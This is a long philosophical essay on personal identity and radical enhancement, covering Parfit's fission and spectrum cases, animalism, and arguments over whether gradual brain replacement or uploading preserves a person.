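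Defenders of the psychological continuity view disagree about what must cause the continuity. If a machine copied the contents of your brain into someone else's, erasing what was there before, Sydney Shoemaker would say that you had moved into a new body, but Peter Unger would disagree. The view faces a more serious difficulty when two later people are continuous with the same earlier one, as with Moravec's copy.

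### The animal and its brain

Eric Olson and other philosophers who defend the biological view, or animalism, hold that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does, regardless of memory or character. Their best argument begins with the living human animal in the sister's chair, which has a healthy brain and seems to be thinking. If she is something other than that animal, then the chair contains two thinkers with exactly the same thoughts, and she has no way to tell which of them she is. It is much simpler to conclude that she is the animal. The view also fits the belief that she was once a foetus, even though no adult is psychologically continuous with a twelve-week foetus.

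The transplant is the hardest case for animalists. On their view, if surgeons move the sister's brain into another woman's body, the sister stays behind with an empty head, and the other woman gains a new organ, as she might gain a liver. Animalists generally concede that this is hard to believe. Some reply with the case of a patient with a brain tumour who can live only if she accepts a donor's brain, which would wipe out her memories and preferences. They argue that it isn't obvious she would die, and that if she might survive, it also isn't obvious that the donor has moved into her body.

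Animalists can also separate identity from concern. Gurba (2023) reports in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Olson and David Shoemaker consider numerical identity irrelevant to moral responsibility and self-concern. The sister could then be the organism left behind and still have every selfish reason to care about the woman with her brain. Gurba disagrees and argues that any account of our identity has ethical implications. Olson's position makes the transplant case less troubling, but it also means that the brother could learn he would survive as an organism and still not know whether he had anything to look forward to.

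On brain-based views, a person goes where the working brain goes. The strongest support for this is a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Parfit (1984) simplifies in *Reasons and Persons*. A surgeon warns a prisoner that he will soon suffer great pain. During the pain, the surgeon will flip one switch to remove all the prisoner's memories, another to give him apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and a third to give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give the prisoner less reason to dread the pain, even though by the end he has no psychological continuity with his earlier self. A defender of the psychological view has to say that the prisoner ceases to exist partway through the pain and that somebody else feels the rest of it.

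If being the same person depends on keeping the same brain, "the same brain" must mean the same organ, not the same matter. Schneider's excerpt in Nautilus quotes Kurzweil's claim that even long-lived neurons exchange all their molecules within a month. A brain-based theorist also has to explain how much of the organ a person needs, since surgeons sometimes remove an entire hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy and the patient survives. That raises the further problem of what would happen to the person if surgeons put each half in a different head.

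Late in his career, Parfit identified a person with the part of a human being that thinks directly. The human animal then thinks only in the sense that a car is noisy because its engine is. This avoids counting the animal as a second thinker alongside the person, but Olson (2015) argues that it creates other metaphysical problems and contradicts every psychological-continuity account, including Parfit's. If the thinking part is the brain, for example, the person could still exist as a preserved brain in a jar after all the psychology had gone, which those accounts rule out.

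### The story of a life

Marya Schechtman instead asks what makes certain actions, experiences and traits truly someone's own, which she calls the characterisation question. On her narrative view, a person creates her identity by understanding her experiences as parts of one continuing life. The person need not tell this story aloud, but it has to fit the basic facts. A patient who believes he won the battle of Austerlitz does not become Napoleon by believing it.

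The view explains why people care about more than their next few moments. A student puts up with years of dull work for a diploma because she sees the graduate as the later part of her own story. It also implies that a thousand upgrades the brother chose as one long project would belong to his life in a way that the same upgrades would not if someone had forced them on him in his sleep.

Infants and people with advanced dementia are difficult cases for the narrative view because they tell themselves no story, yet each is still somebody. One response is to use narrative only to explain what sort of person someone is, and to leave her bare existence to another theory. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions opposing minimalist accounts, on which a person continues as long as bare sentience does, with or without a story.

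### Souls, and no lasting self

Many people feel that all these theories miss something. The prisoner wants to know whether he will feel the pain, and it seems to him that the answer must be yes or no, whatever happens to his memories or neurons. On the further-fact view, he is right, because identity is something beyond physical and psychological continuity. The most familiar version identifies a person with a soul.

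Parfit thought there could have been evidence for souls. In his example, a Japanese woman claims to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age and describes burying a bracelet beside a certain standing stone. Archaeologists then find the bracelet in ground that nobody has disturbed for two thousand years. If most people could do the same, we might have to conclude that something non-physical carries memories from one life to another. We have no such evidence. If souls exist but leave no trace, yours might cease to exist at any moment and another might take over your body and inherit all your memories, without you or anyone else noticing.

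Another difficulty comes from a long series of possible operations that Parfit called the Psychological Spectrum. In the mildest, the surgeon flips one of many switches and the patient loses a few memories, while in the most extreme, the surgeon flips all of them and the patient becomes psychologically just like Napoleon. If survival is all or nothing, then somewhere in the series a single switch makes the difference between life and death. Parfit found that incredible and concluded that in the middle of the series, the question of whether the patient survives has no answer, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap.

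Believers in a further fact reply that without one, we would have no reason to care about the future. Parfit (1982) quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne on continuity: "In itself surely such continuity has no value." But a soul without memory or intention could not plan, act or even think, so Swinburne has reason to value psychological continuity too. Some believers in a further fact do not believe in souls. Coseru (2024) says in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity* that recent defenders such as Lynne Rudder Baker and E. J. Lowe are motivated by the idea that any account of identity needs some immediate form of self-awareness.

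David Hume looked for the self and found only "a bundle or collection of different perceptions." He thought memory produced the illusion of something lasting behind them. Hughes agrees that there is no lasting self and borrows a comparison with England, which has a history and institutions even though any exact date for its beginning would be arbitrary.

Buddhist philosophers disagreed about how far to take the same thought. Reductionists analysed a person into bodily and mental elements. Personalists held that persons are real, but neither identical to those elements nor different from them. Coseru quotes a Personalist text arguing that if there were no self, there could be no killing and no killer. What we call a murder would then be only a change in how matter is arranged.

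Schneider overstates Parfit's view by listing him among those who think nobody survives because there is no person. Parfit wrote that we can truly claim that thinkers exist. He denied only that a thinker is a separate entity beyond a brain, a body and a series of connected events.

### The copy that stays

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec describes an optional copy that is "psychologically modified to prefer staying", while an "emboldened edition" emigrates. Suppose the brother accepts this arrangement. He goes into the clinic on Monday, and two men wake up on Tuesday. Both remember growing up with his sister and signing the forms. One boards a ship, and the other walks home and doesn't understand why he ever wanted to leave.

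Philosophers call a case like this fission. The man on Monday is psychologically continuous with both the emigrant and the stayer. If that continuity were enough for identity, he would be both of them, so they would be the same man, which they plainly are not.

The most common repair adds the condition that a later person is you only if nobody else at that time is also continuous with you. On this non-branching view, the brother ceases to exist on Monday night, and two new people begin on Tuesday. If the voters had refused to allow the copy, he would have survived and emigrated. Allowing the copy, which they meant as a favour, therefore ended his existence, although the man on the ship is exactly as he would have been without it.

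Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. These usually come with identity but can hold without it. The emigrant's memories, plans and character do not depend on whether anyone woke up on Earth. If the brother would have had everything worth wanting without the copy, he still has it with the copy, and a purely selfish man would have no reason to pay the clinic to destroy the stayer. Parfit still defended this view in *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007).

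Parfit's most uncomfortable application of his view is the Branch-Line Case, which he discusses in *A response* (1987). In this case, a person coexists for a while with a replica and then dies. Parfit held that this is about as good as ordinary survival, since the replica carries on the person's memories and character. Suppose the stayer has the brother's original body and falls fatally ill a week after the operation. Parfit would tell him that he is losing very little. The stayer might answer that he is the one about to stop having experiences, and that he has a week of memories the emigrant lacks, though Parfit could count losing those memories as a small loss.

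Robert Nozick tried to keep identity with his closest-continuer theory, which says a later person is you if he grew out of you in the right way and resembles you closely enough, and more closely than anyone else at the time. If two candidates tie, neither is you. Moravec's copy need not produce a tie. The stayer has lost the wish to leave, which may have been central to the brother's character, but he may also have the original brain. Nozick let the weight of such facts depend partly on what the person cares about, so the brother could be the emigrant if he cared most about his ambitions, or the stayer if he cared most about his body. Many philosophers object that whether the man on the ship is the brother should not depend on somebody back on Earth.

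Lewis held that there were already two men walking into the clinic. He thought of a person as a series of stages, and two people can share stages just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The emigrant and the stayer share every stage up to Monday. Each is one person from beginning to end, so nobody has to be identical to two people, and identity still matters.

Parfit replied with a case in which one of the two men dies soon after the division. The stayer dies on Wednesday, having only shared his earlier stages with the emigrant, who lives for centuries. If identity is what matters, the stayer's wish to survive has failed, even though Monday's stage has the same psychological relation to the distant future as it would have had if both men had lived. Lewis answered that the two men share a single set of thoughts before the division, so neither can wish for his own survival in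 particular. They can only wish that at least one of them survives, and one does. Lewis's theory is consistent, but it implies that the number of people in the clinic on Monday depends on what the surgeons do that night. Lewis softened this by counting people who still share all their stages as one for everyday purposes.

### Persons as patterns

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond present human limits, mostly hold a psychological view of personal identity that Kurzweil calls patternism. He argues that the brain's matter changes but its organisation lasts, as the pattern in a stream lasts while water rushes past the rocks. Schneider argues that patternism cannot support the transformations that transhumanists recommend.

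Schneider begins with Reid's objection about the general. Overlapping chains answer it, and she allows that some gradual version of patternism might work. She then asks which changes are gradual enough. Deleting a few bad chess habits seems safe, but erasing a whole childhood does not. A chip that enlarges working memory, a new sense such as echolocation, and the removal of every memory of a failed relationship fall somewhere in between, and patternists have no rule for such cases. Strokes and religious conversions raise the same problem, though a stroke patient never had to decide beforehand whether to undergo the change.

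Her stronger argument adapts another of Parfit's cases. Scientists scan an astronaut's brain, destroying it, and use the data to build an exact replica on a distant planet. If the scan had left the original unharmed, the astronaut would still be on Earth, and the person on the planet would be somebody else. Schneider argues that who you are cannot depend on whether another creature lives or dies. She concludes that the person on the planet is somebody else even when the scan kills the astronaut, and that the same is true of an upload. In the *Nautilus* excerpt, she considers adding a requirement that a person trace a continuous path through space and time. This requirement correctly identifies the original as the astronaut, but it also means that nobody can survive by uploading.

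Her whole argument depends on her claim about the other creature. Nozick and the defenders of the non-branching view reject that claim, and Lewis would say that the scan that leaves the original unharmed separates two people who had shared their earlier stages. Parfit could accept that the astronaut isn't identical to the replica but deny that this is any reason to refuse the trip. A patternist can therefore answer the argument, but only by letting identity depend on whether a rival candidate exists, adopting Lewis's shared stages, or no longer promising that the same person survives.

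Hughes describes two other transhumanist answers. Max More holds that values are the core of identity for most people, so someone survives a radical change if the result fulfils the values he had before. On this view, people who value self-transformation can change more than others and remain themselves. Surprisingly, it also implies that the stayer in Moravec's copying example, who has changed only one preference, may have lost the value that made him who he was, while the emigrant may keep it through centuries of upgrades. Mark Walker accepts that a sudden leap might end a person and recommends many small interventions instead, which leads to the separate debate about replacing a brain piece by piece.

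Hughes gives up the idea of personal identity but proposes that societies might keep it as a fiction because law and moral responsibility work better with it. Coseru doubts that this helps the case for enhancement. He thinks of persons as biological processes that keep themselves going by exchanging matter and energy with their surroundings, and he argues that you cannot take a process apart and swap its pieces as you can with a thing. He admits that an organism's lasting form sounds rather like a pattern, but an organism maintains its own form, whereas a chip depends on whoever supplies its power. People with artificial heart valves are still organisms, though, so his argument is stronger against uploading than against one artificial part.

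### Five cases

The verdicts below depend on details, so each case needs fixing:

- The memory drug erases the last five years and leaves character alone.
- The implant adds a device to an otherwise unchanged brain.
- In the tissue case, a surgeon replaces a damaged tenth of the brain with artificial parts that do the same job.
- In the upload, the scan destroys the brain and only one copy runs afterwards.
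- In the growth case, the brother is strongly connected from each day to the next for a thousand years, but at the end he remembers nothing of his first century.

| Theory | Memory drug | Implant | Replaced tissue | Upload | Thousand years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct memory | Contradictory | Survives | Survives | Disputed | Does not survive |
| Psychological continuity | Survives | Survives | Survives | Disputed | Survives, with little connectedness to the start |
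| Biological | Survives | Survives | Survives | Does not survive | Survives while the organism lives |
| Brain-based | Survives | Survives | Survives | Does not survive | Depends on how much of the brain remains |
| Narrative | Survives if the gap fits the story | Survives | Survives | Disputed | Survives if he can still see it as one life |
| Soul or further fact | Presumably survives | Presumably survives | Presumably survives | Unknown | Unknown |
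| No lasting self | No self; fewer links | No self; links intact | No self; links intact | No self; links intact if any cause will do | No self; few links to the start |

The drug makes the direct memory view contradict itself in the way Reid described. The patient remembers her life of six years ago, so on this view she is the woman who lived it. The woman who swallowed the pill also remembered that life, so she was the same woman too. It follows that the patient is the woman who swallowed the pill, but the view also implies that she is not, because she remembers nothing about that woman.

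Psychological theorists disagree about whether the upload is the same person because they disagree about what must carry memories and character forward. Some accept any reliable process, including one that uses a computer. Others require the same brain, so they consider the upload a replica. Supporters of the direct memory view likewise disagree about whether a copied memory is a memory at all. For narrative theorists, the upload can continue the brother's story without a pause, but the story also has to fit the facts, and it is disputed whether the upload ever had a sister.

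Someone who believes in souls cannot find out whether a soul follows a person's data. Schneider notes that believers need not object to enhancement as such, since a soul might remain in the same body even after radical changes. Survival is therefore a reasonable guess after milder changes, but a weaker one after a thousand years of change, because nothing observable would show whether the soul had stayed.

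On the biological view, the brother survives the thousand years of upgrades if they leave a living human body, even if his mind has become unrecognisable. He does not survive if artificial parts gradually take over until no organism is left, however closely his mind each day follows from his mind the day before. Brain theorists have to decide how much of the original brain must remain for him to survive.

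Continuity theorists can say that the brother will still exist at the end, because the chain of psychological connections never breaks. If they also accept Parfit's view of what matters in survival, they should warn him that he will have hardly any direct connections to the man he becomes. He could therefore have little selfish reason to save for the last years of his life, even if he were certain to live for a thousand.

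## Does replacing a brain piece by piece preserve the person better than replacing it at once?

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described an operation that moves a patient's mind into a computer while he stays awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull, measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that simulates it. The patient holds a button. While he presses it, electrodes override the layer and send out the program's signals instead, and when he lets go, the tissue takes over again. If he notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and starts on the one below. When the skull is empty, the program runs the body through a cable. The surgeon then disconnects the cable, the old body dies, and the patient opens his eyes in a new one. *The Cyborg Myth*, an online essay that argues against this line of thought, says Moravec was the first to formulate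 it.

The button makes the operation more reassuring than a scan that destroys the whole brain, because the patient can compare the program with his own tissue and stop. But the button tests only whether he notices a change. If the program replaced tissue that he needed for noticing, he might miss a change and let go of the button satisfied.

Once the brother's upgrades reached his brain cells, he could replace his neurons over several years, or a clinic could scan his brain and build an artificial one overnight. Many people would accept the slow method but think the fast one would kill them, and they need a reason why the speed matters.

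### One per cent a month

The philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, presents an argument for the slow method that he first published in 2010. Engineers replace one per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. It gives the same outputs for the same inputs and affects the neighbouring tissue in the same way. A month later they replace another one per cent, and they go on for 100 months, a little over eight years. The argument runs:

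1. After each replacement, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every replacement, the Dave of month 100 is the same person as the Dave who began.
3. Therefore, the Dave with a wholly artificial brain is the original Dave.

Premise 2 applies the transitivity of identity a hundred times. Someone could avoid this by dropping identity and saying only that each Dave survives to a large degree as the next. The degree of survival can shrink over many steps, as psychological connectedness does, so the original Dave might gradually die. Chalmers allows for this view but sees no reason to prefer it to saying that Dave lives throughout. Our own brains exchange their matter over the years, and few of us think this is slowly killing us. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a neuron that exchanges its molecules remains a living neuron, while the circuits that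 replace Dave's neurons are not alive.

Chalmers defends premise 1 by considering smaller replacements. Anyone who thinks that replacing one per cent of Dave's brain could kill him has to consider whether replacing half a per cent could, then a tenth of a per cent, and finally a single neuron. If losing one neuron could end a person, the ordinary death of brain cells might already have ended many of us without our knowing.

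Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies by imagining parts of his brain replaced with Lego. He thinks he could survive if a brick replaced one per cent of it, since otherwise fairly common head injuries might be killing people unnoticed. But he could not survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. So even if Dave survives the first replacement, it does not follow that he survives the ninetieth. The obvious objection is that the circuits, unlike Lego, work in the same way as the brain tissue they replace. Weir says that this helps only if working in the same way is enough to preserve a person, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

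Weir is right about the logic, but it is harder to argue that Dave dies than that the Lego patient does. A patient who received more and more Lego would lose his speech, his memory and eventually his pulse, so we could easily find stages at which something had gone wrong. Someone who thinks Dave dies has to place his death somewhere in eight years during which he goes to work, remembers birthdays and feels fine.

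### Heaps and Greta Garbo

Chalmers concedes that his argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but repeating this reasoning implies that a single grain is a heap. Small steps can lead from a truth to a falsehood even when nobody can say which step was wrong.

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, answer the charge that a related argument of their own is a heap paradox. In the heap paradox, everyone agrees beforehand that the large mound is a heap and the single grain isn't. With uploading, people dispute whether the two ends differ, so calling the argument a heap paradox assumes the pessimist's answer, that they do. The reply also works for Dave's hundred months.

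This argument does not work for Parfit's Combined Spectrum, where the two ends plainly differ. The operations in the Psychological Spectrum changed only the patient's mind, but here the patient is Parfit and each operation also replaces some of his cells. In the mildest, scientists replace a few cells with ones that make him very slightly more like the actress Greta Garbo at thirty. In the most extreme, they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. Nobody would say that this woman is Parfit. But each operation differs only a little from the next, so if a small difference could never matter, she would have to be Parfit.

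So the smallness of the steps can't by itself be what keeps Dave alive. Unlike Parfit's patients, Dave keeps the same memories and character throughout. But an argument based on that difference assumes a psychological theory of identity, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks a person goes where the living brain goes.

Parfit's operations are alternatives, so a patient has only one of them. If a patient instead had them in sequence, one small change a month, an unbroken chain of psychological links would connect him to the Garbo-like person at the end, and a continuity theorist could say that he had survived. Parfit thought, as he did about the Psychological Spectrum, that the question of whether the patient survives has no answer in the middle of the range.

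### Whether anyone is left to survive

All this assumes that Dave is still conscious, since otherwise nobody would be left to be identical to him. Chalmers argues separately that he would be, in the fading-qualia argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

Suppose that Dave's consciousness does not last until month 100. Then it either vanishes at a single replacement or fades over several. If it vanishes at one, the engineers could divide that replacement into ten smaller ones, and the same two possibilities would apply to those. If they keep dividing, either his consciousness fades over several of the smaller replacements, or replacing a single neuron, or part of one, takes him from full consciousness to none. Chalmers considers the second outcome extremely unlikely.

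If Dave's consciousness fades, at some stage he must, for example, see only in black and white. But his circuits do everything the tissue did, so he still describes sunsets correctly and insists that nothing has changed. He would be conscious but deeply mistaken about his own experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, and concludes that Dave remains fully conscious, even once his brain is entirely artificial.

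The philosopher John Searle imagined the halfway stage differently in 1992. As chips replace the patient's visual system, he realises that he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. He understands his experience correctly but has lost control of his body. Yet his brain is working exactly as it would have before, so his horrified thoughts have no effect on it. Many people will find this as hard to accept as the delusion of Chalmers's Dave.

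Real patients offer the critics some support. A few people blinded by a stroke insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But these patients have damaged brains, whereas no test of how Dave's brain works would find anything wrong.

Hauskeller, another philosopher, argues that we have little reason to think an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, or any. Chalmers admits that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but points out that we have no idea how neurons could be either, and that nobody knows of a difference in principle that favours neurons. This makes it reasonable to treat the two alike for now. It is weaker support for risking a life on a silicon replacement, because if we don't know how neurons produce experience, we also don't know which of their features a circuit would have to copy.

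*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a test that might help, Schneider's "chip test", in which surgeons replace tissue responsible for some part of consciousness with chips and ask patients whether they have lost anything. If a patient reported that colours had gone, we would know that the chip was a poor substitute. If he reported no change, we would learn less, because a chip that copied the tissue's function perfectly would lead him to say so whether or not he still saw colours.

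Chalmers also argues directly from consciousness to survival. Replacing a few neurons does not interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next. If nothing ever interrupts it, it forms one continuous stream, and a single stream belongs to a single person. Weir repeats an objection by Joseph Corabi and Schneider. "Continuous" might mean only that somebody is conscious at every moment, in which case the early moments could be Dave's and the later ones a newcomer's. If it means that the same person is conscious at every moment, the argument assumes its conclusion.

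The objection is sound, but the newcomer is strange, because Dave might hear the first half of a tune and the newcomer the second, with no break in the hearing. Chalmers adds that if people went through gradual uploading, their families would soon find it ridiculous to think they had died. That is probably true, but as Corabi and Schneider point out, the families would be just as convinced by a replica they couldn't tell apart from the original.

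### From a hundred months to one second

If Dave survives a replacement that takes a hundred months, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes a hundred hours. Chalmers imagines shortening this to minutes, then seconds, until the engineers replace the whole brain at once. He thinks there is a fair case that Dave survives even then, but he is less sure, because large, sudden replacements may interrupt consciousness. He is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before destroying his own brain all at once.

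Wiley and Koene think it is a mistake to prefer gradual replacement. They compare three procedures and assume that all three produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. In the first, tiny devices gradually replace the neurons. In the second, the devices sit beside all the neurons, learn what they do and take over together when someone flips a master switch. In the third, technicians freeze and scan the brain and build the artificial one elsewhere in the room.

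They begin by arguing that distance can't matter. Even a device beside a neuron is perhaps 10 to 100 microns from it, so every procedure moves the brain's work through space. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so these moves add up to between about 900 and 9,000 kilometres, and they ask what difference a few more metres could make. The sum is a poor argument, because if everyone in a full stadium moves one seat to the left, their moves add up to a great distance but the crowd is still in the stadium. But their main point doesn't depend on the sum. Nobody has explained why a person should survive a move of 100 microns and die in a move of three metres.

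Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about time. A "slow" replacement over 100 days would still have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, and a one-day replacement would have to replace a million a second. If the slow version preserves Dave and the master switch kills him, then either there is an exact rate at which he stops surviving, or some rates produce a blend, perhaps 30 per cent Dave and 70 per cent somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd because the resulting brains are identical and no measurement could reveal the difference. They conclude that either all three procedures preserve the person or none does.

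They are optimists, but a pessimist can use their conclusion too. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson imagines that two societies own copies of a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. The British society wants to question him about his work but thinks he suffered enough in life, so it plans to make only a replica. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract foreign visitors. Yet each can only load the same information into a computer in the same way. If nothing distinguishes bringing Wittgenstein back from making a copy of him, it is hard to believe that the Austrians would get the original.

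Parfit could reply that the societies' disagreement doesn't matter, since the person in either computer would have everything about Wittgenstein worth preserving. But anyone who thinks the scan produces only a copy, and agrees with Wiley and Koene, has to conclude that Dave's hundred-month replacement would kill him.

### What keeps going

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends the common preference for gradual replacement, starting with ordinary objects. A tree that gradually renews its cells is still the same tree, but if all its cells were replaced at once, the result would be a new tree. Similarly, you keep your car if a garage replaces its worn parts over the years, but you have a different one if the garage scraps the car and assembles the same model from new parts.

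Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters only because it affects immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. For example, a chair is red today because it was red yesterday. In a slow replacement, each new circuit joins a working brain made up mostly of established parts. It eventually becomes an established part too, and helps keep the brain working when the next circuit arrives. In a sudden replacement, a master switch starts every part of the new brain at once, and none of those parts has ever belonged to the old brain. On this account, slow replacement changes a brain, while sudden replacement destroys it and installs another.

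He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If engineers replace one part per unit of time, 97 parts are established at any moment once the process is under way. At five parts per unit the number falls to 85, and at ten to 70. At 34, they would replace the whole object before any new part became established, leaving none established.

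Weber's argument supports the contrast between years and an instant better than the contrast between years and minutes. The safety of a gradual replacement depends on how long each circuit takes to settle into the brain, and Weber assumes only that it takes some time. If it takes one second, only about one circuit in 6,000 is unsettled at any moment during a 100-minute replacement, and Dave is practically as safe as he would be over 100 months. If it takes a day, the 100-minute replacement is no better than the master switch.

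Weber accepts that at some rates of replacement it will be unclear whether Dave survives. The survival of trees and cars can be unclear in the same way, so he doesn't think this counts against his view. He suggests that we resist the idea in our own case because we imagine the future from the inside, and nobody can imagine half-having an experience. That resistance may be due more to the limits of our imagination than to the nature of survival.

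Slow replacement usually leaves only one candidate for being Dave, but that advantage could disappear. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked what we should say if someone kept all the old planks of a gradually repaired ship and built a second ship from them. Wiley and Koene note that replacing a brain in place need not be destructive either. If surgeons kept Dave's neurons alive and reassembled them, a second man would wake up with a fair claim to be Dave. Weber's account favours the man with the circuits, whose brain never stopped working, while a theorist who cares about the original organ would favour the other.

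Weber's argument also relies on the view that a person lasts as long as the hardware of his mind does. If any reliable cause of psychological continuity is enough, Dave survives however quickly his brain is replaced. On the biological view, the rest of the body matters too, so Moravec's patient ceases to exist when the surgeon disconnects the cable and his body dies, even if his thoughts continue without interruption. Weber notes that the standard biological view may allow Dave to survive if the circuits stay in his skull and his body keeps breathing and digesting. If the engineers then replace his lungs, blood and bones, the organism ceases to exist during the process, though perhaps not at any exact moment.

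Coseru views persons as self-maintaining processes, which can outlast all the matter that passes through them. Dave's brain goes on passing signals for the whole hundred months, but its metabolism stops one cell at a time. Weber and Coseru agree that a process has to continue but disagree about which one, so the slow method preserves the signalling Weber requires but not the metabolism Coseru requires.

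### A dilemma for people who want to change

Suppose the brother chooses the slow method. Weir argues that the brother's reasons probably contradict one another, because people who want to become posthuman tend to rely on two incompatible theories of identity.

On one theory, identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, perhaps about a soul. The brother then has an excellent reason to want to live for a thousand years, since he himself will enjoy them, but he cannot find out whether he will still exist once his brain is silicon. On the other theory, identity is only psychological or physical continuity. His survival is then easy to believe in, but it is a shallow matter that depends partly on how much continuity we decide to require. Weir follows Parfit in holding that this kind of survival matters less than we usually think. He accuses transhumanists of "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch",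 because they use the first theory to make the future attractive and the second to argue that we can survive to see it.

Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and discovers that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. Sosa argues that she should respond by valuing such solids rather than by giving up her love of cubes. In the same way, someone who learns that identity is just continuity should start valuing continuity. Weir replies with the example of a person who treasures amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is only violet quartz, he would be right to change his mind about its value.

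Which comparison fits depends on what someone wanted from survival. Someone who wanted their soul to live on would be like the owner of the amethyst. A woman who wanted to finish her book and see her grandchildren would be more like the lover of cubes, because continuity may give her all she hoped for.

The philosopher Mark Johnston would let people extend their self-concern to successors who are not strictly themselves, but only in bizarre cases that may never arise. Weir answers that transhumanists recommend such cases. Weir is also dissatisfied with Lewis's theory of shared stages, because he accepts Parfit's objection to it.

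Others might give up the demand for survival. Weir quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we might be satisfied if some parts of ourselves flourished in someone who was no longer the same person. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us into a computer. Weir thinks this position is coherent but would attract few people, and he finds the idea of leaving digital replicas of himself to posterity unsettling. He adds that anyone who values continuity for its own sake should avoid radical changes and prefer those that preserve as much continuity as possible.

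Bostrom and others have also suggested that a superintelligence could tell us which procedures preserve identity. Weir doubts this because, if identity is a further fact, no amount of computing power would be enough to work it out from physical and psychological data.

The dilemma is a problem for more than transhumanism. If identity is shallow, the sister's wish to be alive at sixty rests on the same kind of fact as her brother's wish to be alive at six hundred, although she has closer links to her future self. Weir's advice to avoid radical change also counts more against enhancement than against replacement. Dave's circuits leave all his memories, plans and habits as they were, so on the shallow theory he has lost nothing, at least until he begins to enhance himself.

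### Choosing without an answer

Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, that sells a package called Merge, which gradually augments a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years. They recommend "metaphysical humility" about whether the customer would survive. It is difficult even to imagine an experiment that would settle the dispute about personal identity, since a person and her upload would both sincerely claim to be the original person, so a customer should not trust a salesman's assurance that she will survive.

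They propose that a public agency regulate devices that enhance the brain and require sellers to disclose the dispute about identity along with the medical risks. Customers might first see a counsellor, as patients at many American medical centres do before genetic testing. Their most concrete advice is to add to the brain without replacing any of it. AI components could support intact tissue, and biological treatments could keep that tissue alive longer. Even then, they warn, a person might not survive a large enough change.

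This is good advice for a healthy woman of forty, who loses little by waiting. It is less clearly good for a man with a failing brain that no biological treatment can help, because replacement may save him from an otherwise certain death. Chalmers says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were to continue in an increasingly slow biological body.

For someone who has already decided to replace their brain, uncertainty about which theory is right favours going slowly. On Weber's view, the slow method may preserve a person whom the fast one would kill, and the biological view may give the same result if the body stays alive. Theorists who accept any cause of continuity consider the two methods equally good, as do Wiley and Koene. A believer in souls has no reason to think that a soul is more likely to survive the fast method. Since none of the main theories gives the fast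 method an advantage, it is the better choice only if the slow one is medically more dangerous.

### What surgeons and engineers can replace

The technology is still very far from the operation Moravec described. Neuralink's implants read signals from a patient's neurons but do not take over any of the patient's thinking.

An artificial hippocampus would come closer to Dave's circuits. The hippocampus is a brain region that people need to form new memories. Turner and Schneider reported in 2020 that Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California was developing an artificial one for people with severe memory impairment. Such a device would do a job that damaged tissue can no longer do, which is a more modest aim than copying a healthy region so exactly that the person notices no change.

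Surgeons have also grafted new neurons into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, including, in small trials, neurons grown from stem cells. The disease kills cells that produce dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement, and the grafts are meant to restore the supply. The new cells don't copy the connections of the ones that died. But because they are living human tissue, even a strict biological theorist could accept them, though she could not accept silicon replacements.

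Emulation has advanced furthest in very small animals. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A large collaboration published one for an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000, in 2024. Computer models based on the fly's diagram can predict which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar, but they use simplified neurons and have not replaced any part of a living fly. The diagrams come from dead animals and leave out much of what determines how each cell behaves. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Replacing neurons at Wiley and Koene's rate of 10,000 a second would take 100 days for a person and 14 seconds for a fly.

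## Can many small changes add up to losing oneself?

Even if every upgrade leaves the brother alive and conscious, whatever his brain is made of, his mind still changes. He forgets some things, takes up new aims and loses interest in old ones. Each year's changes are slight, but after a thousand years he may have almost nothing in common with the man who accepted the first upgrade.

### How quickly the links run out

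Parfit distinguishes connectedness (direct links such as memories, intentions and traits) from continuity (an unbroken chain of overlapping links). As a rough illustration, suppose that each year the brother keeps 95 per cent of his remaining links to his starting point. After n years he has 0.95ⁿ of them, which is about 90 per cent after two years, 51 per cent after 13 and 49 per cent after 14. If strong connectedness requires half the original links, he is strongly connected from each year to the next for the whole thousand years, so continuity never breaks. But from the fourteenth year on, he is no longer strongly connected to the man who began.

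Nobody has measured such a rate, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Links that survive each year | First year with fewer than half left | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% | None, in practice |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |

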